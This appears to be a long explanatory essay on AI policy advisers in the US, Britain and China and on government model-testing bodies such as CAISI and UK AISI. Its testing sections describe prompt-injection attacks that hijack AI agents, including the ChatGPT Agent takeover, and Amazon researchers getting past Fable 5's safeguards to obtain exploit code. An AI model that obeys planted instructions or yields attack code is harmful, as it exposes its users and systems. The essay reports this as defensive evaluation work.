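Writing down probabilities gives advisers some protection against being judged unfairly when their warnings don't come true. Someone who gives 20 independent warnings, each at 5%, has about a 36% chance of seeing none of them come true, even if every estimate was right. If the memos said only that each event "could happen", colleagues will remember 20 false alarms. Recording the probabilities lets a fair-minded successor check the adviser's whole record, including the times the adviser said 95% and was wrong.

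## Advisers to presidents and prime ministers

A dozen offices usually have to clear a White House memo before it reaches the president, and any of them can change or delay it.

### From a memo to a signature

The question that advisers must answer may come from the president, the chief of staff, or an earlier order with a deadline, and its wording limits their answers. In January 2025 President Trump told his advisers to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". They would have found it hard to respond with a proposal to license new models.

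The staff of a White House policy office then write a draft. The National Security Council handles subjects such as chip exports, the Office of Science and Technology Policy handles research, and the National Economic Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director handle other parts of AI policy. Often only one or two people do most of the writing.

On security questions, officials a few ranks below the cabinet meet first to discuss the draft, followed by the deputy heads of departments and then the cabinet members. Senior people have little time and mainly want to hear about disputes, so whatever the first group agrees on tends to stay agreed, and an adviser who persuades that group may never have to argue the point again.

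The staff secretary, who controls the papers that reach the president's desk, collects the views of senior aides while the budget office and the Justice Department clear the text. The president gets a short memo that sets out the choice and who objects, sometimes with boxes to tick. A staff secretary doesn't normally choose the policy, but can send a paper back if an important aide hasn't seen it.

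No statute makes a president follow these steps, and the last word before the signature belongs to whoever the president listens to last.

### The 2022 controls on chip exports to China

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also required Americans to have a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips. Commerce had the legal authority, but much of the pressure for the controls came from a small group in the White House.

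Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser. Tarun Chhabra ran the technology team at the National Security Council, and Saif Khan worked on chips there. Jason Matheny, who in 2017 had urged effective altruists to take government jobs, coordinated policy on technology and national security until he left in July 2022. Chhabra and Khan had both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded. They thought that computing power would largely determine who led in AI, and that leading in AI could matter much more than leading in an ordinary industry.

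Khan published a version of the idea in 2020, before he had any power to act on it. He and Carrick Flynn proposed that democracies restrict exports of chip-making machines so that China would still have to buy its best chips from them. Three years earlier, Flynn had written that nobody knew which AI policies to push for. The 2022 controls went further than the 2020 proposal by covering chips as well as the machines.

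Sullivan explained the new approach in a speech three weeks before the rules came out. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

The first version had a gap that shows how much can depend on a drafter's technical choices. A chip needed a licence only if it passed two tests. Its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 passed both:

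312 × 16 = 4,992, with a data rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but needed no licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese companies had about a year to buy chips that were nearly as good before the Commerce Department removed the data-rate test in October 2023. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a newer chip that Nvidia had designed the same way.

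The Biden administration tightened the controls again in 2024. Trump kept them but weakened them. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip well above the limits, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

Some new controls would probably have come without Sullivan's group. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and in 2021 a national commission on AI that included Matheny had recommended tighter controls on chip-making machines. The Commerce Department justified the rules mainly by China's military use of the technology. The group seems to have added the focus on chips for training large models, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few senior officials were thinking about such models.

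Whether this advice was cautious is also debatable. The controls slowed Chinese developers but gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and may have contributed to the kind of arms race Miles Brundage worried about in 2017.

### The 2023 executive order

After ChatGPT's release, work on AI spread across the White House. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, ran the work on an executive order. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI and another former member of the Georgetown think tank, helped shape it, as did Arati Prabhakar's science office. Researchers at RAND, which Matheny led by then, also contributed. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test their models before release. Biden signed the order on 30 October, two days before Britain opened an international summit on AI safety.

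The Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 specific actions in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for over 50 federal bodies. They covered civil rights, jobs, immigration and government purchasing, as well as reporting requirements for developers above a compute threshold. This breadth probably helped the order through clearance, since most departments got something they wanted, but it also gave opponents more to object to. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

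Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office (Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). It was one of 78 Biden-era actions he revoked with a single signature, and it had lasted just under 15 months.

Some of the work done under Biden's executive order on AI continued after the order ended. Biden's budget office had used the order to make agencies appoint chief AI officers, and Trump's budget office kept that requirement in April 2025. The government's testing institute also continued, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But companies no longer had to report on large training runs, the requirement that mattered most to people worried about frontier models.

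### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Three days after the revocation, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a replacement policy. He assigned the job to Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office; David Sacks, the new AI and crypto czar; and the national security adviser. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined them as a senior policy adviser.

Dean Ball arrived in mid-April, about fourteen weeks before the plan's deadline. He had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and had earlier managed a programme on state and local government at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to MeriTalk. By his own account, he was the plan's primary staff drafter. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, one day late, and Ball left the following month.

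The plan listed more than 90 measures, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Most aimed to speed up AI development, build infrastructure and compete with China. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) reported that Trump signed three related orders the same day. They promoted exports of American AI, eased the building of data centres, and barred federal agencies from buying what Trump called "woke" AI. The orders mattered because the plan had no legal force of its own.

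The plan promised to clear away regulation, but it also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, called for research into how models work and how to control them, and proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Someone who wanted the government to prepare for severe risks could find a good deal in it to support.

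It is hard to tell who put those measures in. The plan appeared under the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* calls Krishnan "an architect" of it. That is compatible with Ball's account, because the person who writes most of a plan often doesn't decide what stays in it. Trump told guests at a holiday party that without Krishnan, things on AI "would not function well".

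Krishnan also helped to write the December 2025 order against state AI laws, though his side did not get everything it wanted. After a draft leaked, prominent Trump supporters objected that it would stop states from protecting children online and regulating data centres. The White House softened the text after weeks of debate. The Spokesman-Review reports that Trump handed Krishnan the pen after signing the order.

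### The June 2026 order on access to new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The model alarmed officials who had previously shown little interest in AI safety. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street firms to discuss it.

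The White House began preparing an order that would let companies give security agencies early access to their strongest models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes weeks of negotiation over the order's wording. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep the lead in testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. Others asked why the Treasury, which had no obvious expertise in software flaws, should have a leading role in fixing them.

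Trump's advisers wanted quite different things:

| Adviser | Position in May 2026 | What they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | The same |
| Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael | Secretary of War and his research chief | To stop misuse of the models and keep them from China |
| Kevin Hassett | Director of the National Economic Council | An approval system like the one for new drugs |
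| David Sacks | Co-chair of an outside advisory council | No system that could turn into a licence |

The descriptions of Wiles, Bessent, Hegseth and Michael come from unnamed White House officials quoted by TechCentral.ie. Hassett made his suggestion in public, and Wiles rebuked him for it on social media. Hassett's own council was also divided. Semafor reports that the order's opponents found sympathetic officials there and in the vice president's office.

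#### Why Trump cancelled the signing

Sacks's status was unclear even to close observers. He had stepped down in March, but a senior adviser to the president told Fox Business that Sacks would "always be" the AI and crypto czar. In May he was still attending official briefings. Kratsios, staff secretary Will Scharf and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took Sacks through the draft, and he accepted it at first, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

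He then changed his mind. The night before the signing, planned for Thursday 21 May, he began saying that a later administration could make the voluntary review compulsory. After his call the next morning, Trump cancelled the ceremony while some of the invited executives were on their way to Washington.

Most accounts give Sacks the main role in this, but there are other explanations. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump beforehand. Pigman reports that Musk denied it and that Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to the president only afterwards. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If that is right, Sacks may have given Trump a reason to do what he already wanted.

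Trump's dislike of regulation can't be the whole explanation, though, because twelve days later he signed an order that was almost the same.

#### How his aides revived the order

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, who worked with Bessent and Cairncross, with getting the order signed. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful, so it couldn't put off a decision forever. Officials worked through the weekend, and on Monday 1 June Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night and signed it on Tuesday, after aides finished the wording that morning.

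The main change was to cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. One source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks was responsible for shortening the period, making the framework voluntary, and limiting it to advanced models. This gives him too much credit, because passages from the May draft quoted in Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) show that it was already voluntary and covered only frontier models. Sacks may well have brought about the cut to 30 days, but technology companies had been asking for 14 days before he stepped in, so they could also be credited.

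Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government gets access to a model up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners". Many news reports give the limit as 30 days before public release. Since the partners would normally get a model before the public does, officials could have it for considerably longer than a month before it goes on sale. An adviser who relied on the press coverage would have misinformed a minister about when the government gets access.

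The order also largely settled the dispute between Commerce and the intelligence agencies. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Commerce has only a consulting role, through the institute that contains CAISI. The Treasury kept its role and leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws.

#### What happened after the signing

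The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Before they had finished, the White House used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners using Fable 5 chaotic. Later in June, the White House pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Saif Khan, who had left government by then, told Politico that the administration had hired none of the experts it needed because it had dismissed the risks. He called the result "almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reports.

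The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both argue that the system is voluntary in name only, though the two groups have very different politics. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, said when Trump signed the order that it did almost nothing to protect Americans. These claims are difficult to check because the administration did not publish the framework after finishing it in August. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still secret in mid-October.

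Sacks had warned that a later administration might use the order to make companies get the government's agreement before releasing models. Companies did come to need that agreement for some models, so he could reasonably say that events proved him right. But Trump's own administration imposed the requirement within weeks, using export powers it already had and could have used without the order. If the order made a difference, it may have been by getting officials used to the idea of deciding who may use a model.

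### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026 prominent people in the industry were warning that AI development was moving too fast, and Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, saw this as an attempt to repair the industry's image. At the end of the month the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House committing them to internal and external reviews of their work. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to the post.

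Clayton is a lawyer with no background in AI research. He spent more than two decades at the firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up its cybersecurity practice, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had been director of national intelligence for two months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Sacks and Krishnan had come from venture capital, so the job passed from investors to a national security official. This was not clearly a move towards caution, since Clayton had told CNBC in September that no American should think a pause was a good strategy, and he said after his appointment that "the risk of not being first is high".

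The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, says the group will leave companies with the main responsibility for managing risks. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that need no new law. The administration can extend the group's work or hand it to an agency.

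Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Wiles, Bessent, Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. Sacks's views seem to have shifted since May. KUNR reports that he has backed AI executives' warnings and the idea of slowing down, though he told the executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to do it. He still seems to oppose government control more than caution.

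In November Clayton also became temporary head of the Office of the National Cyber Director, until the Senate votes on Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). Under the June order, the National Security Agency must consult the National Cyber Director before deciding which models the order covers. For now, Clayton both oversees the agency as intelligence chief and is the official it must consult. This may speed up decisions, but it leaves one fewer independent official to object to a bad one.

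The Force is already working with companies, though its report is not yet due. On 3 December members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have a committee of independent directors meet to review compliance. The White House's statement mentioned no penalty for breaking these promises, but Clayton can check whether the companies have kept them at about the time his report is due.

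### Why some decisions last longer than others

The main attraction of working for a president is speed. Aides revived the June order in twelve days, while Congress has spent years on AI bills without passing a broad law. But a successor can undo a president's policy just as quickly, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

The legal form of a decision is only a rough guide to how long it will last. The 2022 chip rules were legally about as easy to undo as Biden's 2023 order, since Commerce can change them easily. They lasted because many people in both parties wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Biden's order had few Republican defenders, and opposing it was party policy by the time Trump returned to office.

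An adviser who wants a measure to last should find out early whether anyone in the other party would keep it, and may do better with a narrow order than a broad one. A measure can also survive if it creates something the next administration can use. Trump's officials had little use for the reporting duty, but they could give the testing institute new work, such as evaluating Chinese models.

### Britain and China

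An adviser's influence is sometimes easier to trace in Britain, because governments there often commission a named person to write a public report. In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, for a plan to make more use of AI. He made 50 recommendations, and in January 2025 the government published them with a response to each and said it would take all 50 forward. Prime Minister Keir Starmer then made Clifford his adviser on carrying out the plan, a post Clifford left that summer. Anyone can compare what Clifford proposed with what ministers accepted, but their agreement doesn't prove he changed their minds, since a government tends to choose a reviewer whose advice it expects to like.

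China's leaders hear from outside experts more formally. The Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, holds regular study sessions at which an academic lectures on a subject and offers suggestions. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI at the session on 25 April 2025. Gao Wen of Peking University had done so in October 2018.

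Xi Jinping spoke after Zheng and called for China to become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. He said AI brought risks the country had never faced, and he wanted faster work on laws, and systems for early warning and emergency response, to keep AI safe and controllable. State media reported these remarks at length but did not publish Zheng's lecture.

An academic in this position has the attention of every senior leader at once, which hardly any American adviser gets. But party offices choose the subject and the speaker and go over the text beforehand, so a surprise like Sacks's phone call is unlikely. The lecture may serve mainly to tell officials across the country what the leadership already thinks. There is some evidence for that in this case, because China had added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, two months before Zheng spoke. At least that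 part of Xi's message did not start with Zheng.

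## Technical staff in government testing bodies

An adviser telling a president or minister what a new model can do usually gets the facts from the company that built it or from a government testing body. The company knows more, but officials have more reason to trust government testers because they aren't selling the model. In the summer of 2026, however, the US government intervened in two releases of frontier models, and its own testers seem to have had little say in either case.

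### From access to a decision

In the United States and Britain, government testers get access to a model only if its developer agrees. By May 2026 all five leading American developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

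Testers often want a different version of the model than customers will use. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. If a model with safeguards refuses to write attack code, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse, and a determined attacker may get around a refusal. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, with experts from other agencies.

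Testers have to turn a worry into something they can count. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To test whether an outsider could take over an AI agent by hiding malicious instructions in material it reads, such as an email, the testers planted such instructions and counted how often agents followed them. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model followed them 12 times as often, on average, as agents running the American models in the comparison. The ratio depends on which attacks and which American models the testers chose, so an official who quotes it should know both.

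The number of attempts in a run limits what a tester can conclude from failures. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 30 failures in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and a 1% success rate is still enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

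The testers write up the results for the developer and for other agencies. CAISI describes the changes it hopes for as voluntary product improvements, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

Somebody then has to brief an official, who probably won't read the full report. Suppose a new model completed six of 20 simulated attacks on a company network and its predecessor completed one. The official needs to know whether anyone was defending the simulated networks, whether a skilled criminal could already do as well without the model, and what the developer could fix in the three weeks before release. A good briefer also says which dangers nobody had time to test.

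The government's response depends on which official hears the briefing. The commerce secretary can restrict exports, and a cybersecurity agency can warn the owners of vulnerable systems. CAISI itself can't delay a release, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

### The CAISI job notice

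In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team. According to NIST, the recruit will develop and run evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, including tests of how well they perform as agents. The recruit will also run machine-learning experiments, build the testing software, and work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Other duties include tracking how AI is spreading and explaining findings to officials, which requires clear writing and speaking.

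NIST considers only experience and does not accept education as a qualification. A doctorate therefore doesn't count in itself, though the research behind it might. There are two grades:

| Grade | Experience required |
| --- | --- |
| Lower (ZP-IV) | One year at about the GS-12 level, a mid-career federal grade, doing AI research or building software systems, and working in a technical team |
| Higher (ZP-V) | One year at about the GS-14 level, designing research methods or systems, and leading technical teams |

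Applicants could qualify partly through unpaid work, such as volunteer projects. Every applicant must also show four general competencies, including customer service. NIST limits résumés to two pages and doesn't read beyond that.

NIST is using direct-hire authority, which lets it recruit faster where there is a severe shortage of candidates, without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans. The hiring manager receives every application that meets the minimum requirements, so a résumé has to impress that manager as well as get past the personnel office.

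NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition. It may also impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The agency can consider its own "needs and interests", which might make a new tester nervous about reporting something unwelcome. Recruits must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards.

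The limited term fits what Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", but said this was hard because they could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The drawback of frequent turnover is that testers who leave take their knowledge of how earlier models behaved with them.

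### How outsiders built the British institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100m for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. That month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made him the taskforce's chair.

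Hogarth found that the technology department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had come from a doctorate at Cambridge to advise the technology secretary. Hogarth brought in outside experts. Yoshua Bengio joined an advisory board, as did Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The taskforce also signed contracts with research groups, including the one that became METR. Jade Leung came from OpenAI that autumn. Meanwhile, Matt Clifford, who later wrote the government's AI plan, was helping Sunak prepare the international summit at Bletchley Park.

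On 2 November, at the end of the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, and the taskforce became part of it. Several leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models. The process took about seven months. The outsiders' technical knowledge clearly shaped what the institute did, but Sunak already wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and the summit gave everyone a deadline.

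The United States announced its own institute around the same time. Christiano later became its head of AI safety, and Transformer still listed him in that post at CAISI in 2026.

### Money, pay and legal powers

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The office has a much wider job than the other two bodies, because it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and also promotes European AI.

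| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founded | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | November 2023, from a taskforce | Early 2024 |
| Legal basis | No law of its own; part of the Commerce Department | No law of its own; part of the technology department | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not testers |
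| Yearly budget | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan in 2026 | Roughly $80m to $90m | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | NIST's performance-based scale, below a federal ceiling | Civil service pay plus large technical allowances | The Commission's ordinary scales |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer says Britain has almost six times as much as CAISI. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counts the $10m that Congress provides, while Transformer adds half of a $10m loan spread over two years. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80m to $90m.

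If each specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits, the $10m would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, offices or travel. Representative Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a basis in law would provide $20m a year, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously. FedScoop reports that he thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100m. Transformer attributes the smaller figure to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which is $20m for CAISI.

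UK AISI gets around civil service pay limits by adding a technical allowance to the normal salary. In 2025 it advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, with the allowance making up more than half of the top salary. These salaries are much lower than a leading AI company would pay but far higher than the department could normally offer. NIST also has a more flexible pay system than most agencies, but federal law caps ordinary salaries at a little under $200,000.

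The EU AI Office pays less but has more power. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require developers to reduce risks. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

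A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert, which the office must assess. Members serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. Academics can influence enforcement by serving on the panel, without becoming officials. The office also hires contractors, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9m of technical help, including work on evaluating dangerous capabilities.

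These legal powers don't guarantee good tests. A developer can comply with a demand for access and still know far more about its model than the official examining it. UK AISI has no power to demand anything, yet Transformer found that the developers' documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. This comparison is crude because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies kept secret. UK AISI is also better connected within its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Leung was UK AISI's chief technology officer while she advised the prime minister.

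### The June 2026 export directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. CAISI seems to have tested the model shortly before the government intervened. UK AISI and several private testers had also tried to break Fable 5's safeguards.

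At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

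The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, could write the same demonstration.

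If that is right, the method added little to the existing danger. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge "by all accounts". Officials could still have worried that a better version of the method would unlock more dangerous abilities.

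CAISI exists to answer this sort of question, and its parent department issued the order. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to, in which CAISI's tests had little influence. CAISI's director had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. Nobody has published what, if anything, CAISI told the decision-makers, so it is hard to know whether they rejected its advice or hardly considered it.

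The legal basis was also weak in places. The letter covered foreigners from every country, but it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, most recently in a 2014 opinion. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

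On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government relied on a request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards a wider release. According to Transformer, CAISI again had only a peripheral part in delaying and then approving the release. A tester who wants to influence such decisions therefore needs to know which White House officials will take part, and to brief their staff before a crisis starts.

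### A finding that changed a safeguard

In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise and block the method. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. The fix made the model slightly less useful because the classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic described the change in detail, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that his department had spent two weeks working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. There is less evidence that the fix worked. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers agreed the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments by then, so outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's findings.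 CyberScoop gives the block rate as 99.9%, which would let through ten of every 10,000 attempts, compared with 100 at a rate of 99%.

Government testers at CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that could use a web browser on a customer's behalf, which OpenAI released in July 2025. The weaknesses looked harmless at first, but by combining them with hidden instructions like those used in the DeepSeek tests, the testers could take control of the computer the agent was using about half the time, and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI also described the work publicly, so the account doesn't rest on OpenAI's word alone, though both had an interest in making the partnership look useful.

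### Gold Eagle

The June executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House named Gold Eagle. It is meant to help companies and agencies use AI to find flaws, then check that the flaws are real and get them fixed before attackers can use them. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

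Gold Eagle is a voluntary programme that uses agencies' existing powers, not a new regulator or the place where companies get their models approved. Section 2(d) of the order sets it up as a clearinghouse for software flaws, while Section 3 deals separately with testing AI models and forbids using that process to create a compulsory licence. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* reads the order the same way, but the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that AI developers could voluntarily submit their models to Gold Eagle for evaluation before release.

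CAISI has no stated role in it. Section 2(d) names the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the White House announcement of the launch in July mentions neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department. CAISI's staff may still help informally, but they can't count on seeing the data on real flaws that AI has found, which would help testers judge whether their simulated attacks are realistic.

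Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* points out that the announcement also left out who would take part, how the programme would choose which software to examine, and how long participants would keep flaws secret. Deciding how long to keep them secret is difficult because early disclosure warns users but also tells attackers where to look.

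The National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models Section 3 covers, wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times) reports that some administration officials were annoyed because they thought the order had told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. Someone who wants to test models for cyberattack abilities may now have more influence at the NSA than at CAISI, but would need a security clearance and could say much less in public.

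In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could get its findings to decision-makers, though critics fear it will also make those findings easier to suppress.

### Whether testing lends approval to a release

Critics of voluntary testing worry that it makes a release look safer without making it much safer. The company chooses whether to take part, can release the model whatever the testers find, and can then tell customers that the government examined it. Lutnick's use of the word "approve" strengthened that impression, even though no law required his approval for Fable 5 and CAISI had no power to approve it.

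Secrecy makes this worry more serious. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details of the White House's framework for vetting models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Neither OpenAI nor the government had to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Customers could know that a model had been reviewed without knowing what the review tested or whether the model did badly.

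Defenders of testing can reply that the releases would go ahead anyway, so officials and the public are better off if someone independent looks for flaws beforehand. The ChatGPT Agent case supports this, because without CAISI an attacker might have found those weaknesses first. Testing also trains people a future regulator would need, and a government that waited for a law before hiring testers wouldn't know how to use its new powers at first.

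The reply is strongest where testers can publish what they found and what they didn't have time to examine. It is weaker in the United States while CAISI's reports stay secret, because a company can quote the favourable parts and outsiders can't compare them with the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a neutral body assign accredited auditors to AI companies, so that developers can't choose their own. That would make auditors more independent, but a company could still advertise a weak test as proof of safety.

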